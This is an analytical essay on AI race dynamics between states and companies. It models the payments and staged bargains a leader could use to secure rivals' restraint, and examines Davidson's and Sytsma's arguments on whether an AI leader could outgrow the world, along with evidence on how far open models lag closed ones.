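In every column, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a competitor is just behind, has a reason to take more risk. This complicates negotiations over restraint, since inspections reveal how capable each side is. But when enmity is moderate, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

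Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so the percentages are illustrative. The model also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the whole outcome and that teams can't improve their capability during the race.

### The smallest payment that works

The model doesn't include payments, but they are easy to add. For example, two teams could know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ = 0.2 and enmity of 0.6.

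Without a deal, the follower will overtake the leader if the leader is too careful. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, for a payoff of about s − 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the follower 0.4s, so it holds back only if 0.4s is at least s − 0.2. The leader can therefore go no higher than s = 0.2/0.6, or one-third, and it wins the race with a two-in-three chance of disaster.

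Now suppose the leader wants to take every precaution. With the leader at s = 1, the follower could overtake it with safety just under 0.8, which would be worth 0.8. Stopping is worth 0.4. The leader therefore has to pay the difference:

e − Δ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

After paying, the leader has 0.6, compared with 0.33 from racing. It would be willing to pay up to 0.67.

The follower would gain from this deal even without the money. Stopping is worth 0.4 to it if the leader is fully safe, while racing is worth only 0.13 because the leader would probably cause a disaster. The deal includes a payment only because the follower can't bind itself to stop and could start again once the leader slows down.

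Doubt raises the price. If the follower thinks there is only an even chance that the leader will pay, it needs a promise of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. That is more than the leader's limit of 0.67, so there is no deal, although both would have gained from one. In general, if the follower expects payment with probability q, the two can agree only if

(e − Δ)/q ≤ 1 − Δ/e

which simplifies to q ≥ e. The size of the lead drops out, because a larger lead reduces the price and the leader's gain from the deal in the same proportion. In this example the follower has to be at least 60 per cent confident. Teams that dislike each other more also need to trust each other more.

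A second follower as capable as the first would also need 0.4, and the total of 0.8 would again be too much. Benefits that are cheap to copy can solve this. If online access to a model costs the leader only a quarter of what it is worth to others, the leader can provide access worth 0.8 at a cost of 0.2. But the leader can also switch off online access at any time, which gives the followers more reason to doubt that it will last.

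OpenAI's clause covers a much easier case. A company probably feels little enmity (e) towards a rival that shares its values, and when e is smaller than Δ the follower will stop without payment. The clause does not cover competitors that OpenAI distrusts, and a race with them would be the most dangerous.

### Why a follower would doubt the promise

A commitment problem arises when a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot be sure that the other will keep it. Here the bargain itself makes the problem worse, because the leader has a reason to pay only while the follower could resume the race, and a follower that stops falls further behind. In the example, the payment needed to keep the follower from restarting drops from 0.4 to 0.2 when the leader's advantage reaches 0.4, and to zero at 0.6. After that, the leader can stop paying without losing anything. A follower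 that foresees this will want the whole payment in advance, but then the leader must worry that the follower will take the money and restart.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies an extreme version of the problem, in which other governments fear that the United States will use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and may attack before it can do so. The paper gives two reasons why such governments might not believe an American promise. One is that power changes incentives. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The other is that intentions change, either because new leaders take office or because existing leaders want different things once they are able to get them.

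A government can't prove its good faith here by making a large sacrifice up front, as it often can elsewhere. A country that secretly planned to dominate others would gain even more from keeping them calm than a peaceful one would, so it would make the same sacrifice. Public promises are somewhat better, because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power needs a good reputation less.

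Patell and Guest think the real situation may be less difficult. Other governments don't know whether AI can bring that much power, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would want to use that power against them. (Whether a leader could outgrow its rivals is disputed.) These governments may need only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than attacking.

### Paying in stages

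One remedy is to divide the bargain into small steps, so that neither side risks much at any one of them. The leader could pay the 0.4 in eight instalments of 0.05, each due after inspectors confirm that the follower is still holding back. The follower could first halt its programme and dismantle it only later. The last instalment is the hardest to secure, because a leader that skips an early payment risks a new race, but by the last one its system is finished and it risks nothing. Larger early payments would leave less for the leader to withhold at the end, but they would also give the follower more reason to take the money and leave.

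The United States tried a staged bargain with North Korea in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for yearly deliveries of fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea then restarted its plutonium programme. The freeze had held for eight years, which is a long time in AI development, but each side came to believe the other had cheated.

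### Chips that keep the promise

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests using hardware to make access to a model irrevocable. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that can inspect and encrypt everything going in and out. Tampering with the case would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chip. A leader could then encrypt a model so that it runs only on certain chips in the follower's own data centre. The follower could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back. The leader would also know that the follower could not copy the model or remove its safeguards.

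The follower would then already have what it would otherwise only be promised. But the chips would have to withstand tampering by a government that physically holds them, and both sides would need to trust the factory. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version can work, but they list unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security.

The design's update requirement also makes access harder to guarantee. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips might stop working unless they receive a software update every three months or so. If the leader controlled the updates, it could still cut the follower off. Even irrevocable access covers only the model the leader has handed over. If the leader builds a much better one two years later, the follower must again rely on a promise to share it.

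### Visible limits on one's own power

Patell and Guest look at how a country leading in AI could restrict itself. American developers could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, and could insist on being told about secret weapons developed with AI. Patell and Guest expect each measure to be weak alone but hope that several together would reassure other countries. The strongest measure, a model that cannot or will not help attack another country, is beyond current methods. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a foreign government would also have to make sure that there was no second, secret model.

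Patell and Guest also consider a deposit that a leader would lose by breaking its word. If the deposit were money, the leader could wait until it was returned and then attack. AI chips avoid this problem, because the United States could keep a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for as long as it kept its word. If it didn't, the host could seize or destroy them. But a deposit large enough to restrain a dominant power may be more than any government would put up, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept this today.

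Their proposals address whether the leader would attack, which is only part of what a follower wants to know. A government could be convinced that it was safe from American weapons and still doubt that it would ever receive the medicines.

### Is the coalition strategy just another race?

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence, "the only winners will be machines", because developers are closer to building such systems than to controlling them. If he is right, a coalition that built one first would have no benefits to share.

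Defenders can answer that a bigger lead gives a coalition more time for safety. The race model partly supports this. In the two-team example, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lets the leader increase its safety from one-third to one-half. But denying a rival chips may also make that rival more hostile, and if enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9 at the same time, the leader's safety stays at one-third. The coalition also has to use the extra time for safety. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, which would help, but a coalition that feared losing its lead would be tempted to relax the rule.

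Critics also say that an offer backed by overwhelming force is a threat. Whether it is depends on how the coalition would use that force. If the coalition would fight only to defend itself, a country that refused the benefits and attacked nobody would be no worse off, and the proposal would be an offer. But the 2024 essay links giving up competition with not having to fight, and a government in Beijing could reasonably take this to mean that competing would be enough to start a fight, which would make the proposal a threat. The coalition could remove the ambiguity by promising never to attack a country for developing AI, but Beijing would have the same reasons as before to doubt its word.

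The third complaint is that payment rewards whoever threatens to race. In the sums above, the price of stopping is e − Δ, so a follower that narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 can ask for 0.5 instead of 0.4, and one that seems more hostile can also ask for more. Countries without an AI programme might start one in order to be paid to stop. A leader could reduce this temptation by giving the same benefits to countries that never raced, if the benefits cost little to copy. It would still have to give a serious rival something extra, or accept the race. Governments make similar payments in other fields when they consider the alternative worse, as the United States did with North Korea.

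### Putting the four questions to Amodei's proposal

Membership is an offer to a country that has never had advanced chips, since refusing leaves it where it was. But a country that buys them freely now might lose them by staying outside. Compared with what would normally happen, the proposal is a threat to that country, even if nobody owes it any chips.

Few countries would have a reasonable alternative to joining. Nvidia, ASML and TSMC are all based in countries that would probably be among the first members. A government that refused could turn to Huawei, but the coalition would also try to keep Huawei's suppliers from getting chipmaking machines. On Zimmerman's account, closing off other sources makes the pressure easier to call coercive. Each new member with a chip industry would leave outsiders with fewer suppliers.

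The coalition can justifiably demand that governments stop using AI to repress people, because people have a right not to be repressed. It has a weaker claim to decide who may build powerful AI unless its members accept comparable limits. A critic in Current Affairs calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points to the US government's own conduct. Amodei shares some of this concern. The Decoder reports that in *The Adolescence of Technology*, written between the two versions of his plan, he urged democracies to avoid any use of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries and warned of too few "fingers on the button". His June 2026 proposal would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and restrict surveillance. But if each member keeps full authority over its own affairs, it is unclear who would enforce these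 standards against the United States.

Much of the harm would fall on people whose governments refuse to join. They might go without new drugs because of a decision they could not influence, as ordinary Iraqis suffered under sanctions aimed at their rulers. The coalition could avoid this by giving medicines to everyone and reserving chips and military protection for members. That would be fairer, but it would remove one of the main rewards for joining.

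## Whether a leader in AI could outgrow its rivals

A country leading in AI would have little need to pay or threaten others to secure their restraint if its economy grew so large that theirs hardly mattered. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative, Tom Davidson argues that this could happen. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and asks whether a country could gain one through growth and trade rather than the more obvious route of military force. He deliberately leaves out war, including the chance that other countries would attack to stop the leader.

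### Growth that speeds up

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would remain so if both grew at 2 per cent a year. Davidson expects the larger economy to start outgrowing the smaller one once AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build chips and robots, which would act as additional workers and produce more output, so its economy would grow faster as it got larger.

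He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is the time in years and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times the current size. Take two economies of 60 and 40 that have nothing to do with each other, with k = 0.001. They start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
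|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Before the end of year 17 the larger economy would become infinite, so the equation can only describe a limited period.

Both economies follow the same path, with the smaller one always about eight years behind. As growth speeds up, that eight-year delay becomes a larger gap in output. Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for the leader to end up with nearly all of it. He thinks that with the best possible technology, output could double in weeks.

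### Davidson's objections to his own argument

Unlike the two economies in the example, countries trade with one another, and when they do, the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

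Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States to more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold around the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70 per cent of the total. The comparison is generous to the argument, because Britain started from a tiny share and never came close to producing half. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

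No country makes everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have the largest economy and would still outgrow the others. Because it could do so well without a deal, it might negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead, or it could gradually reduce its dependence. He also expects the loss to be brief, because an economy that doubles every year soon recovers.

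This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, and the others' by only one-third, from 40 to 27, the others would outgrow the leader. But the others would also lose access to the leader's AI, so nobody can say in advance which side would suffer more. The leader would also recover faster if trade stopped later. Under Davidson's equation, an economy that fell from 60 to 20 would take 33 years to recover, but one that fell from 1,500 to 500 would take 16 months. A leader would therefore do better to keep trading until growth was very fast, but that would give the others years to copy its technology.

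Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, in which rivals copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technology that already existed. AI developers also reveal information that rivals can use. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on a developer's output, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

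He expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. In his example, an American AI system directs workers in a German factory to build better robots. Germany then has the robots and the people who know how to make them, and it can tax the proceeds. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that make Americans richer.

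Some people who expect very rapid AI progress think that copying would be too slow to matter, which is persuasive if the leader's rivals have only human engineers. If the leader's AI did a century's research in a year, a rival that spent that year working out how to build the leader's robot would end up with one that was about a century out of date. But a rival that also has AI a few months behind the leader's can copy faster too.

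Davidson's last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 100 people held equal shares of the economy, any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

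He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of global output, accepted some losses and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies would do this to authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power and ran the economy with obedient AI systems might also try.

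### Space and a single company

A lead based on technology would fade once the leader ran out of things to discover and its rivals caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might take 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep that share indefinitely. A country with only 60 per cent could use space to increase its share if getting there first allowed it to take nearly everything, but Davidson doesn't know whether getting there first would allow that.

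A company could also try to outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a competitor caught up, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

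His own estimate is that soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI would already have improved itself a lot by then, but he still thinks the company would probably fail. Its government would have strong reasons to intervene long before the company succeeded.

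### RAND's model of widening gaps

Davidson's argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, looked for other ways a temporary lead could become lasting. The title refers to a state in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer contest it.

His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI is (x), how widely their economies use it (z) and how much hardware they have to run it on (h). He measures the gaps in logarithms, so 0 means equality, 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Once the initial head start is over, and if hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows:

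change in x = (λx × x) + (β × z)

change in z = (ρ × x) + (λz × z)

The λ terms are normally negative, because followers copy technology and adopt it later. A λx of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves from being used, and ρ measures how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves.

A lead can become self-sustaining in three ways. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research so much that λx is positive, and the technology gap widens on its own. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wide use improves the leader's AI and the improvements lead to wider use. The third way is the hardware moat, in which the leader spends its extra income on data centres that the follower can't afford.

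The flywheel can work even though followers copy quickly. In Sytsma's example both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a gap in use of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, the point at which the push from better AI equals the pull from late adopters. By the same reasoning, a gap in use of 4.5 can sustain a technology gap of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20. That is far more than the original 1, so both gaps keep growing. In general, when both λs are negative, the gaps widen if

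βρ > λxλz

which in this case is 0.81 against 0.04.

Scarce hardware breaks this loop, because better AI can't lead to wider use when there are no more machines to run it on. ρ drops out, and the outcome now depends on how strongly extra income increases the hardware gap (μ) and how fast that gap would otherwise close (λh). When investment responds quickly, the leader still pulls away if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

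The table applies both conditions to three of Sytsma's illustrative cases.

| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, gaps widen | 0.09 > 0.02, gaps widen |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, gaps widen | 0.01 < 0.015, gaps narrow |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, gaps narrow | 0.0005 < 0.06, gaps narrow |

A chip shortage can stop a moderate lead from growing. With a strong flywheel, it only slows the growth, and the gap between the leader and its rivals eventually doubles every four and a half years instead of every year.

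### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let investment respond quickly or slowly. The table shows the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps narrow | Gaps widen, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap |
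|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Results for the other head starts fell within these limits. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five runs in eight. A positive λx means that a technology gap reinforces itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Someone who accepted everything else in the model but gave self-reinforcing progress only a one-in-ten chance would put the chance of a hundredfold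 gap at about 13 per cent, not 51.

Sytsma had no historical evidence for β and ρ either, and let each take any value from 0 to 1. The equations also set no upper limit on the gap. He notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap could settle at a very large size instead of growing forever. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

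The most useful result is probably the 82 cases in which a hundredfold gap opened without an intelligence explosion. Almost all of them came from the hardware moat. They show that a leader could pull away even if its technology kept leaking to others, although this rarely happened under these assumptions.

### What a follower could do

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond when the leader's income reached five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's AI research and restricts its access to hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other markets, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap within 20 years.

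| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the gaps caused by an intelligence explosion if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that early action matters more than forceful action, because a small gap produces weaker feedback. The evidence for this is mixed without an intelligence explosion, because strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. A follower would also have more time without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short article on the same research, gives a median of about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold gap in that case, compared with 10 years in an intelligence explosion.

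Because Sytsma tested the policies only on runs that he already knew would end badly, the results leave out the harm of acting against a lead that would have faded. A real government could not tell so early whether a lead would last, and trying to deny the leader resources might start the hostile race it feared. The government would also need to control something the leader depends on. China could withhold rare earths from an American leader, and the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, but most countries have no comparable leverage.

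### How quickly AI spreads now

The best available measure of diffusion is how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used a different method in September and estimated 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

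The lag varies with the model and the task. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. These lags show no clear sign of growing, though one would expect them to if a technology gap were already reinforcing itself. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found the lag of leading Chinese open models had shrunk to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for most of 2025.

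Such estimates may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. They also cover only released models and omit any that a leading developer keeps for its own research. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with those unreleased models.

A short lag is also less reassuring if growth speeds up. If both economies grow at 3 per cent a year, a leader four months ahead has an economy 1 per cent larger than its rival's. If output doubled every year, the leader's economy would be 26 per cent larger, and if it doubled every month, 16 times as large.

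A model that can be downloaded may still be hard to use widely. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and runs only on a group of powerful chips, so most people who can download it can't run it. In a Mozilla survey, 73 per cent of large companies had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent had adopted open models, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Closed providers also took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models there were open, but their low prices mean that heavy use doesn't necessarily bring in much money. The evidence against a lasting technology gap is therefore stronger than the evidence against a lasting advantage in hardware, which depends on who earns the income and builds the data centres.

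### Would growth explode at all?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, even if it matches human abilities. One common reason is that the slowest steps in production limit total output. Suppose every product needs equal amounts of two kinds of work, and one kind becomes a hundred times faster while the other stays the same. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 50.5, so output roughly doubles. Spread over 20 years, this adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be remarkable but not explosive.

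Davidson assumes that AI and robots can do everything people do, so human labour would no longer limit growth. But energy, minerals, building permits and slow experiments still could. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, and notes that economists don't usually treat technology this way. He argues that a lead could still become self-sustaining if people remained necessary, though perhaps at a different speed.

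If economies keep growing at similar, steady rates, as most economists expect, their relative sizes won't change and Davidson's argument fails at the first step. A hundredfold gap would also be out of reach, because the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years. A more ordinary advantage of 2 points a year would make the leader's economy 49 per cent larger relative to the follower's over the same period. That would matter a great deal in a trade dispute but wouldn't make the follower irrelevant.

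History gives some support to both sides. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* discusses whether AI could repeat the divergence of the industrial revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. That gap lasted for generations. But Britain lost its early lead over the other industrial countries, even though it banned the export of much of its machinery until 1843.

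Economists' doubts deserve considerable weight, because growth has been roughly steady in recent history despite many new technologies. But the industrial revolution sped up growth, and no technology so far has been able to replace all human labour. An intelligence explosion followed by rapid robot-building therefore remains possible, but we can't estimate how likely it is from Davidson's equation or Sytsma's simulations.

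### Can a country wrong others by outgrowing them?

Growth by itself is not coercion on Nozick's or Wertheimer's account. The leader makes no proposal, and it violates no right because no country is entitled to a fixed share of world output.

Other countries can still end up worse off. Suppose one of them spends 5 per cent of its income on fuel and metals, and the leader's demand raises the prices of both tenfold. The same purchases would then take half its income. People don't usually think a buyer wrongs others by bidding up a price, but the case for compensation gets stronger when the buyer is rich enough to price whole countries out of things they need.

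Blocking diffusion is harder to defend than growing. A leader that keeps its own inventions secret withholds something that belongs to it. But in Davidson's account the new machines would mostly be in other countries, so the leader would also have to stop German or Korean companies from selling them. On Zimmerman's view, this would make it easier to call any later pressure coercive. The leader would also make the whole world poorer, including its own citizens, to keep others behind. It could justify this for weapons and perhaps for the most dangerous AI, but hardly for medicines or farm machinery.

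Taking resources in space raises a different problem, because nobody owns them yet. John Locke argued that people may take unowned things if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A country that took nearly all of the sun's usable energy would fail that test. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, although governments disagree about whether a company may keep what it mines there.

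A generous leader could avoid all these complaints by sharing its technology and paying for what it took. Other countries might then live very well, but only for as long as the leader allowed it, like servants with an indulgent master. That dependence would give them reason to object even if the leader had never wronged them.

### Bargaining with a much larger economy

If some trade between the economies of 60 and 40 in the earlier example were worth 10 a year to each, ending it at the start would cost the larger economy a sixth of its output and the smaller a quarter. In year 16, ending it would cost the larger less than 1 per cent and the smaller 9 per cent. If the larger country then threatened to end the trade, the smaller would have little reason to think it was bluffing.

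The leader could also get its way through offers rather than threats. In year 16, it could give the smaller country a tenth of that country's output for about 0.7 per cent of its own. Even if this is not coercion, a leader that could make similar offers to dozens of governments could influence their votes, laws and choice of allies. Paying others for restraint would become very cheap for the leader just as it stopped needing their restraint.

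Outgrowing its rivals would not let a leader win every dispute. The American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and perhaps a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either, largely because both have nuclear weapons. A supplier that the leader could not replace would also keep its leverage, and could even ask for more, since a richer customer has more to lose from a cut-off. The leader would therefore have good reason to buy such suppliers or build its own before a serious dispute arose.

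Sytsma stresses that a decisive economic advantage would enable a country to dominate others but does not mean that it will. That would depend on who controls its government and its AI. A leading country whose companies compete and whose voters can remove the government would find it hard to block diffusion for years, because many of its own people would lose money. A small group running the economy through obedient AI systems would find it much easier, and the country's citizens would have as little leverage over that group as foreigners did.
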